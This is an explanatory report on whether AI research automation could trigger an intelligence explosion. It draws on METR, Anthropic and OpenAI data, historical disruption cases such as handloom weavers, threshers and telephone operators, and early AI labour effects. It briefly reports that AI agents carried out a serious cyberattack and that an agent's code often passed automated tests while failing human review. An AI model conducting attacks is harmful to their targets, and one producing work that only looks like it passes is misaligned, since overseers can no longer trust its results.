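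Developers have partly got round the problem in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, by training models on their own successful attempts. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether the result improves.

The method is harder to use in biology, where an answer may depend on a slow and expensive experiment, and harder still where people disagree about what a good answer is. Ord points out that even unlimited compute might not make today's kind of AI good at tasks without a clear way to score the results.

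### How short each round can get

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, but AI improves in steps. Developers have to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can help with the next one. Ord shows that improving in steps makes infinite growth at a finite date much harder to achieve. The time each step takes has to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many steps to fit into a finite period, and AI must also improve without limit over those steps.

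Suppose the first round takes a year. In one case, every round takes half as long as the one before. In the other, the second round takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on.

| Rounds completed | Years elapsed if each round halves | Years elapsed if round n takes 1/n years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 |
| 100 | just under 2 | 5.19 |
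| 1,000 | just under 2 | 7.49 |
| Infinitely many | 2 | never |

If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's model, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If round n instead takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, because the third and fourth rounds together take more than half a year, as do the fifth to eighth, the ninth to sixteenth, and so on. After ten years, AI would have completed about 12,000 rounds and each new one would take about 43 minutes, but growth would still be finite.

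The size of each improvement matters less than how quickly the rounds get shorter. If they shorten fast enough, adding the same fixed amount each round makes the total infinite in a finite time. This can't happen if every round takes at least a day, however large the finite improvement in each round.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite the tools around it in seconds, but this soon stops helping if the underlying model stays the same. Improving the way developers train a model takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making technology would take decades. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can take three months or more. Companies could shorten the rounds by training more efficiently or repeatedly improving an already trained model, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

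A minimum generation time would not make progress slow. If every generation took a week and raised some measure of AI by 10 percent, the measure would rise about 140-fold each year. Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would go through four phases. At first, people do nearly all the research, and progress is exponential at human speed. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter and growth speeds up. Once generations cannot get much shorter, progress is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, AI approaches some limit and levels off. This limit could be far below the greatest possible intelligence if it comes from today's chips, neural networks or training data.

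Observers could not tell how growth will end just by watching it speed up. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20 percent, then 30 percent looks explosive, but the total would never become infinite, even if the pattern continued forever. Ord therefore suggests that governments consider requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

Some measures could even reach infinity without AI's abilities becoming unlimited. Suppose researchers measure how many tasks a system completes, on average, before it makes a mistake. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks scores about 1,000, and one that never fails scores infinity, even though its success rate is only 0.1 percentage points higher. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete is similar. An infinite score would mean that AI could do those kinds of tasks perfectly at any length, but it might still lack creativity or the ability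 to learn quickly.

### Work that researchers cannot share out

The standard equation includes a penalty for duplicated work, but it assumes that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, instead assumes a limit on how much research effort a project can use at any moment. In this model, the limit rises only as people or AI systems find better ways to divide and coordinate the work.

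Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, gives two reasons for a ceiling. First, many experiments consist of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but do not make each one finish sooner. Second, a million AI researchers would have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings.

If coordination improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual predictions still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology, an explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Past estimates of r cannot distinguish between these cases, because human research teams never grew quickly enough to test whether coordination limits growth.

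AIs doing research may be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything the others know, without years of education. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. AI could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of copies, for instance by becoming more intelligent or by thinking in more varied ways than today's nearly identical copies do.

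Researchers could test part of this fairly cheaply. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and finding the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat others' work. Researchers could then measure how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

### Narrow and broad ability

Even if AI research accelerates sharply, the rest of the economy might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability, which helps AI find better algorithms, from broad ability, which makes it useful in the wider economy. Only narrow ability is part of the software loop. An AI company could double its algorithmic efficiency every month for a year, a 4,096-fold gain, and end up with a system that is excellent at optimising code but only slightly better than before at running a hotel.

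This could happen if more efficient algorithms improved narrow ability much more than broad ability. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, but practical work often depends on unrecorded information and on results that are hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow ability is more likely than broad ability to accelerate in the near term. They expect the acceleration mainly in fields such as software, games and mathematics, perhaps with breakthroughs in computational chemistry, while messier fields change slowly.

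The separation would not be complete. Software is part of nearly every business, so a company or government with far better software than its rivals could gain a great deal of power while economic growth still looked normal. Narrow progress could also turn into broad progress. A system trying only to raise its score on research benchmarks might discover how models can learn from far fewer examples and keep learning on the job, and businesses such as hotels could use those methods too.

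## How far AI research is automated so far

Most models of an intelligence explosion begin with fully automated AI research, which no company has achieved. AI writes most of the code at leading companies and does a growing share of the research work with little supervision. It is much worse at working out how to answer an open question. The companies hold most of the data on this automation, and outsiders have tested only parts of the work.

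### What the companies report

At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues collected. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

The share of code written by AI is easy to count but hard to interpret, because an engineer who used to write 100 careful lines may now approve 500 lines from an AI system that do the same job. The share of research work done by AI is closer to what matters, but it is still modest. If AI instantly did work that had filled 26 percent of researchers' time, the total speed-up would be only 1.35 times, by Amdahl's law. The gain is smaller if some of that 26 percent is work that nobody would have done without AI.

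In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty.

Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the rise was not measured on a fixed set of tasks. It could overstate the improvement if researchers have learned which tasks agents do well, or understate it if they now hand over harder ones.

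OpenAI announced at the same time that it had an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. Before June, the agents had run for less time than the staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices.

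Running time and spending measure the inputs to research, and an agent can run for eight hours without achieving anything. OpenAI also found that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, but they also had much more compute. Still, the agents do seem to help. One team used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but stopped because so few people came.

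### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizons let outsiders compare models from different companies. METR finds a model's horizon by fitting a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, then reading off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The doubling time measured since 2023 is 131 days, or almost sevenfold growth a year. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, puts the latest pace at about tenfold a year. It also predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of companies' compute.

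The latest models are approaching the limit of what existing tests can measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to build and check, and Fox warns in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that this makes the most recent figures especially noisy.

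The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how long a task would take a person, not how long a model works unaided. In a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, Anthropic compares METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the use of its coding tool, where only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than about 42 minutes. In that tool, users interrupt the model, and it stops to ask them questions.

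A 50 percent success rate is also too low for work that nobody will check, so METR publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is always much shorter. If the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, a model with even odds on a 16-hour task would have four-to-one odds, or an 80 percent chance, only on tasks of up to four hours.

Automatic scoring can make success look more common than it is. In 2025 METR gave an agent a few real software tasks, and its code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review.

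### Trials with programmers

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took about 20 percent longer when AI was allowed, although they believed it had made them faster. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how today's agents affect programmers' speed.

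Feedbagel's *METR Adjusts Developer Productivity Experiment Design Due to Unreliable AI Impact Data* recounts that METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but could not reliably measure how much AI sped programmers up. In February 2026, METR explained that more and more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the people who gain most from AI, which would make the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not measure time properly when someone ran several agents at once. Based on conversations with participants, METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier.

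Without a usable trial, researchers have relied on surveys. In one METR published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had its earlier trial in mind.

Anthropic's surveys of its staff have the same weakness. METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey results gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

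### Choosing and judging research

Most of these measures cover well-defined tasks, but research also involves choosing experiments, judging ideas and noticing when an approach has failed. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would work, or which next steps were worth taking, though only in some situations. But they also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

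In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on whole research projects, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on AI and further credits for computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

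The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They proposed hypotheses much like those of the original authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the AI budget unspent. AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of feedback, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have tried something else. A second attempt at one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

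Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis's co-author Arvind Narayanan had long doubted that AI could do this kind of work. Still, the AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human ones, so bias is unlikely to explain the result. Developers have since released stronger models, but nobody has published a repeat of the test with them.

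AI-written papers have sometimes passed peer review, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds. A developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

In November 2026 Kelly Hong of Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on tasks based on Epoch's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that score highest on its benchmark index, so even the best benchmark scores do not guarantee work of that quality.

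A difference between the tasks helps reconcile these results. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten human experts at tasks with a fixed metric to improve, such as training a GPT-2-sized model faster. In the shadow evaluations, the agents also had to decide what would count as an answer, and they failed at that part.

### Why more code does not mean equally fast progress

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. AI was not necessarily improving eight times as fast, because code is only one input to researchers' output, and that output is only one input to AI progress.

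Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to the increase. They all imply that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is the obvious one to question.

Suppose that a researcher's output is proportional to code^0.4 × other work^0.6, and that progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, as in Tadepalli's example. The table shows what eight times as much code would achieve if other work and compute stayed the same.

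| | New code is as useful as old | Much of the new code is padding |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged | 8 times | 8 times |
| Useful code | 8 times | 3 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Speed of AI progress | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

The exponents are only illustrative, and the last step is especially uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, and the company estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a gain about ten times as large as the one observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a 40-fold speed-up in labour would far more than double the pace, and guesses that about fivefold would be enough. If that guess is right, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace, which is a good reason to doubt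 that the gain was fourfold.

### Whether progress has sped up

Progress on benchmarks has sped up, but the first acceleration came too early for automated research to be the likely cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, when the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast. The time horizons that METR measures began to grow about 40 percent faster that October. Both changes came around the time companies introduced reasoning models and invested more in reinforcement learning.

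The evidence for a second acceleration comes mainly from METR's assessment of Anthropic. A small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period began in March 2024, so METR was comparing recent progress with a pace that was already fast.

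The size of the speed-up depends on how one measures it. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its improvement since, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

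METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). However, Tadepalli argues that extra compute for experiments could still explain much of the acceleration. METR's evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers.

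Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking the assessment properly. The company told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. Its public statements have also been less informative than its private ones. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

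The leading AI companies' combined revenue, a measure that does not depend on benchmarks, has also been growing faster, though neither OpenAI's growth nor Anthropic's has sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

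Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up since late 2025, and AI is probably one of the causes. The evidence for a similar speedup across the industry is weaker. Even if the pace of progress had doubled, that would not show that the acceleration can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each extra point of capability to make research about 15 percent more productive.

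### What AI researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of these measurements existed. Of the 25, seven had written relevant papers, eight had taken part in conference workshops, and ten came through personal contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. People who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to accept, so the totals do not represent AI researchers in general.

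Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. They disagreed about how close it was. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas.

Both groups had reasons for their views. Company researchers had watched earlier objections fail and could see progress from the inside. But their employers need to impress investors, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one participant said that anyone who raised the subject there risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

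Later evidence partly supports both sides. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI, which is roughly what the shadow evaluations found. One company researcher guessed that reaching a time horizon of 40 hours might take five more doublings, which implies a starting point of a little over one hour. By June 2026, METR's figure had reached at least 16 hours, more than three doublings above that starting point.

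Field and colleagues report that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep more and more of the strongest coding and research systems for internal use, out of public view. In a stricter count, limited to the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about models able to do AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on governments.

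Among those who expected secrecy, the most common argument was that releasing such a model would help competitors. Ten also mentioned that chips are scarce, so a company that serves customers has fewer left for its own research. A former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. On the other side, a startup founder pointed out that the companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and need revenue to show investors. A PhD student suggested that a company might keep its largest model to itself and still earn revenue by using it to train the cheaper ones it sells.

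## How earlier technologies disrupted society

Power looms, threshing machines and telephone exchanges could not design their own successors, and most took decades to spread. Many people still lost their livelihoods to them, and some were worse off for the rest of their working lives.

### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels argued in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* that industrialists were growing rich while workers stayed poor. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that the statistics largely supported Engels. Output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent, but few people who were adults in 1780 lived to see those gains.

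Allen thinks the pause was part of how industrial growth worked, not the result of bad harvests or the wars with France. New technology increased the demand for capital, so the profit rate rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent. Owners invested much of their profit in more machines and buildings. Wages began to keep up with productivity only when the country had enough capital to make full use of the technology.

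Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes this account, using newer estimates of national output.

| Change from 1780 to 1840 | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 46% | 38% |
| Wages, measured by what workers could buy | 12% | 21% |
| Wages, measured against the prices of what Britain produced | not estimated | 44% |

The two wage measures differ because cotton cloth and other exports became much cheaper, while workers spent much of their pay on food. Suppose the price of cloth halves, while the price of bread and a mill worker's pay in shillings stay the same. She can buy no more bread, but her pay now buys twice as much cloth. If she also produces twice as much cloth, her share of the mill's output is unchanged.

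Crafts calculates that labour's share of national income was 56 percent in 1800 and 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell from 56 to 44 percent. Profits did take a larger share, but on Crafts's figures the gain came at the expense of landowners. He also points out that the population was growing about three times as fast as before 1770, which in earlier centuries would have cut wages by about a quarter.

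Crafts's figures make Engels' pause a doubtful precedent for the owners of AI taking most of the gains, although people often cite it as a warning that they will. He does agree that living standards rose slowly, by only about 12 percent in the half-century after 1770. It is much clearer that particular groups of workers lost heavily.

### Weavers and threshers

Machines at first helped handloom weavers. After inventors mechanised spinning, demand for weavers rose, and their weekly pay increased from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Power looms then took over the weaving. By 1830 weavers' pay was back to 75 pence, although prices were higher than in 1770. Crafts cites figures of 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and 43,000 in 1850. Anyone counting jobs in 1820 would have thought the trade was flourishing, although pay had peaked 15 years earlier. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for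 weavers in 1808, and a royal commission advised against one in 1841.

Threshing, which separates grain from the rest of the plant, provided up to half of farm labourers' winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers began to buy it in large numbers after 1810. A horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest followed across 45 counties.

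In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused riots. They used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate the machines, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with machines and 13.6 percent of those without.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but they had not been more violent before that.

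Caprettini and Voth estimate that each machine led to about 6.5 extra riots when they use soil to predict where the machines were, compared with about 0.4 in their simpler analysis. They think the simpler figure is too low, partly because their records miss most machines. The higher figure is hard to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots, but both methods suggest that the machines caused unrest.

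The effect was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby, probably because labourers near a town could find other work. The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The riots also helped bring about political reform, starting with the Reform Act of 1832. That was fast by the standards of the time, but most farm labourers could not vote until 1884.

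### Why factories were slow to gain from electricity

New York and London had power stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity had made business more efficient. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David wrote that an observer in 1900 might have said that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". He compared this with the slow gains from computers in the late twentieth century.

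The buildings were largely the reason. As History News Network explains in an article on David's work, a steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all the machines through belts. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and arranged the work to suit the belts. Replacing the engine with a big electric motor saved little if everything else stayed the same. Owners gained more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then spread the machines over a single floor, put them in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest.

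Switching to electric motors meant redesigning or replacing factories that still worked, and many owners waited until their old factories wore out. Devine (1983) found that steam engines supplied about 80 percent of the power for driving American factory machinery around 1900. Electric motors supplied 78 percent by 1929, some 45 years after a factory first used them. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply only after the First World War.

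Electrification is better evidence that a technology's benefits can be slow to spread than that new technology does harm. Much of the burden fell on owners of old factories and on people who had to wait for electricity. Most American farms still had none in 1935, when the federal government set up an agency to pay for rural power lines.

### What happened to the telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, an operator connected each telephone call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almost all operators were young women. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began to replace them with automatic exchanges in 1919 and finished in 1978. The technology for automatic exchanges dated from 1889, so automating this one narrow task took about 90 years.

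AT&T was slow to automate its telephone exchanges, even though it had plenty of money, made its own equipment and knew the technology well. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes the delay to how much of the business depended on the operators. AT&T had to change its telephone numbers, directories, billing and prices to suit the new exchanges.

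Automation also paid off mainly in large cities. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible pairs of callers, while one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Operators could easily manage a small exchange, so AT&T had little reason to replace them until the equipment improved or the town grew.

After years of preparation, engineers could switch a telephone exchange to automatic operation in a few minutes, and the number of young women working as operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened to the operators. They used family trees compiled by genealogists to trace more than 27,000 of them from one census to the next, even if they had changed their names when they married. They compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, in cities with and without automatic exchanges.

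Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have a job if their city had automated. Among operators of all ages who still worked, automation raised the chance of moving to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points.

Young women who entered the labour market after automation were as likely to find work as those before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not previously employed any, and more became waitresses. But in cities where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment fell after automation because employers were not hiring enough to make up for the lost jobs.

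The government studied the problem but did little to slow the change. In 1933, the Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor published a report on displaced telephone operators. Of 78 displaced women in the report, 51 had found new jobs within a year, many at lower pay. Congress held hearings on technological unemployment in 1940, two decades after AT&T's first automatic exchange.

### Shorter adoption lags

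| Technology | Starting point | Wide use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Watt's steam engine | 1769 (patent) | 1850–1875, when it added most to productivity | 81–106 |
| Power loom | 1785 (patent) | about 1850, when few handloom weavers remained | 65 |
| Threshing machine | 1786 (invention) | by 1830 in wheat-growing areas | 44 |
| Electric motors in factories | about 1884 (first use) | 1929, with 78 percent of drive power | 45 |
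| Automatic telephone exchange | 1889 (invention) | 1940, with 60 percent of AT&T's telephones | 51 |

New technologies now reach most countries much sooner after their invention than older ones did. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended this work to 31 technologies. It found that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

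Part of that fall may be an artefact, because the slowest cases for recent technologies are still missing from the data. A technology invented in 2005 cannot yet have taken 50 years to reach a country. The lag also measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, not how long most people there take to start using it. Vietnam, for example, had as many personal computers per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies use new technologies about half as intensively as rich ones, although the gap seems to be closing for the most recent technologies.

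### What carries over to AI

These cases strongly support the claim that technology can do serious harm without explosive growth. British output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year between 1770 and 1830, slower than in most rich countries today, yet in those years weavers lost most of their pay and labourers revolted against threshing machines. Historians study such cases partly because they were severe, so these examples do not show that every new technology does as much damage.

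These cases also suggest that the damage depends on what other work is available. Labourers near towns rioted less, and young women who would once have become operators could become typists. A London School of Economics blog post based on Caprettini and Voth's paper recommends welfare support and alternative employment rather than limits on the pace of adoption. That advice is sensible when a machine does one task, but it would be harder to follow with AI, because the same system might be able to do the operator's job, the typist's job and many of the new jobs that employers would otherwise create.

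Sceptics such as Narayanan can cite the same history. Automatic exchanges worked well enough for AT&T by 1919, but the company took another 59 years to install them everywhere. Companies that adopt AI also have to change their records, rules and division of work, and many will find this as difficult as AT&T did.

Unlike these earlier technologies, AI can already do some of the work needed to adopt it, such as adapting a company's software or training its staff. An automatic exchange could not rewrite AT&T's billing system, and an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. The historical cases therefore can't show how much time AI would save. It would probably help less where the delay comes from buildings, permits or customers' habits.

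Suppose that adapting to a technology takes 40 years, and that AI can do three quarters of the work ten times as fast. That part then takes three years instead of 30, but the other quarter still takes ten, so the whole process takes 13. That is slow compared with an intelligence explosion, but it would be much harder on workers than a 40-year transition. If people work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, an occupation that disappears over 40 years can shrink entirely through retirement. Over 13 years, only about a third of the workers would retire, and the rest would have to find something else to do.

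## What AI has disrupted so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there are only about four years of evidence on what today's AI has disrupted. AI agents have carried out a serious cyberattack. Young people's employment has weakened in the jobs most exposed to AI, though it is unclear how much AI contributed. American data show no sign of widespread job losses, and the most serious financial and energy problems have so far only been warned of or forecast.

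### Why AI's spread looks both fast and slow

The number of people using AI has grown very fast. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users, while ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023. Survey results on AI at work are more mixed. In the table, the figure for workplaces is the Census Bureau's, from Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The figures for employees are Gallup's, from Kemp (2026), *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. The share of working hours comes from Nordqvist (2026), *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, and the last row comes from McKinsey's global survey, in Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), *The state of AI in 2026*.

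| What the survey measured in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| American workplaces that use AI | 25% |
| American employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| American employees who use it every day | 16% |
| American working hours that people spend using generative AI | 6.3% |
| McKinsey respondents who say AI has added to their company's profit | 37% |

The Census Bureau counts each workplace once, whatever its size. Suppose a town has 99 shops with two workers each and one hospital with 200. If only the hospital uses AI, 1 percent of workplaces use it, but about half of the town's workers work there. Gallup's 53 percent includes people who ask a chatbot a few questions a year.

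Changes in survey questions can also make adoption look faster than it is. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) traces the Census figure from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The figure then jumped to about 18 percent after the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, rather than only in producing goods and services. The new wording accounts for roughly half of the apparent rise since late 2025. Gallup's figures show real growth, since daily use was only 10 percent in the third quarter of 2025 (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*).

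The hours people spend using AI show how much they rely on it. The survey that Nordqvist describes found that 45 percent of employed adults used generative AI for work in May 2026. If it took up 6.3 percent of all working hours, the average user spent about 14 percent of their time on it, or five and a half hours of a 40-hour week. It saved an estimated 2.2 percent of all working hours. That is a real benefit, but even if people turned all the saved time into extra output, the gain would only about equal one ordinary year's productivity growth. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan used an older estimate of 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours to argue that adoption was slower than the number of users suggested. The share has since grown, but his point still holds.

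AI has affected profit least. In McKinsey's survey, 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but the share who saw any effect on their company's profit was no higher than a year earlier. Saved time adds little to profit if people spend it on unimportant work. Cost also limited use, according to about a fifth of respondents. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

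### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest signs of disruption at work are among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, and ranks occupations by how much a language model could speed up their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the 40 percent of occupations ranked highest and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the highest-ranked occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

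Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

The cause seems to be less hiring, since young people already in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave them than before. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI, and was flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the paper, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI is better at reproducing what people learn from textbooks and written procedures than what they learn from experience, which would explain why older workers have not lost out.

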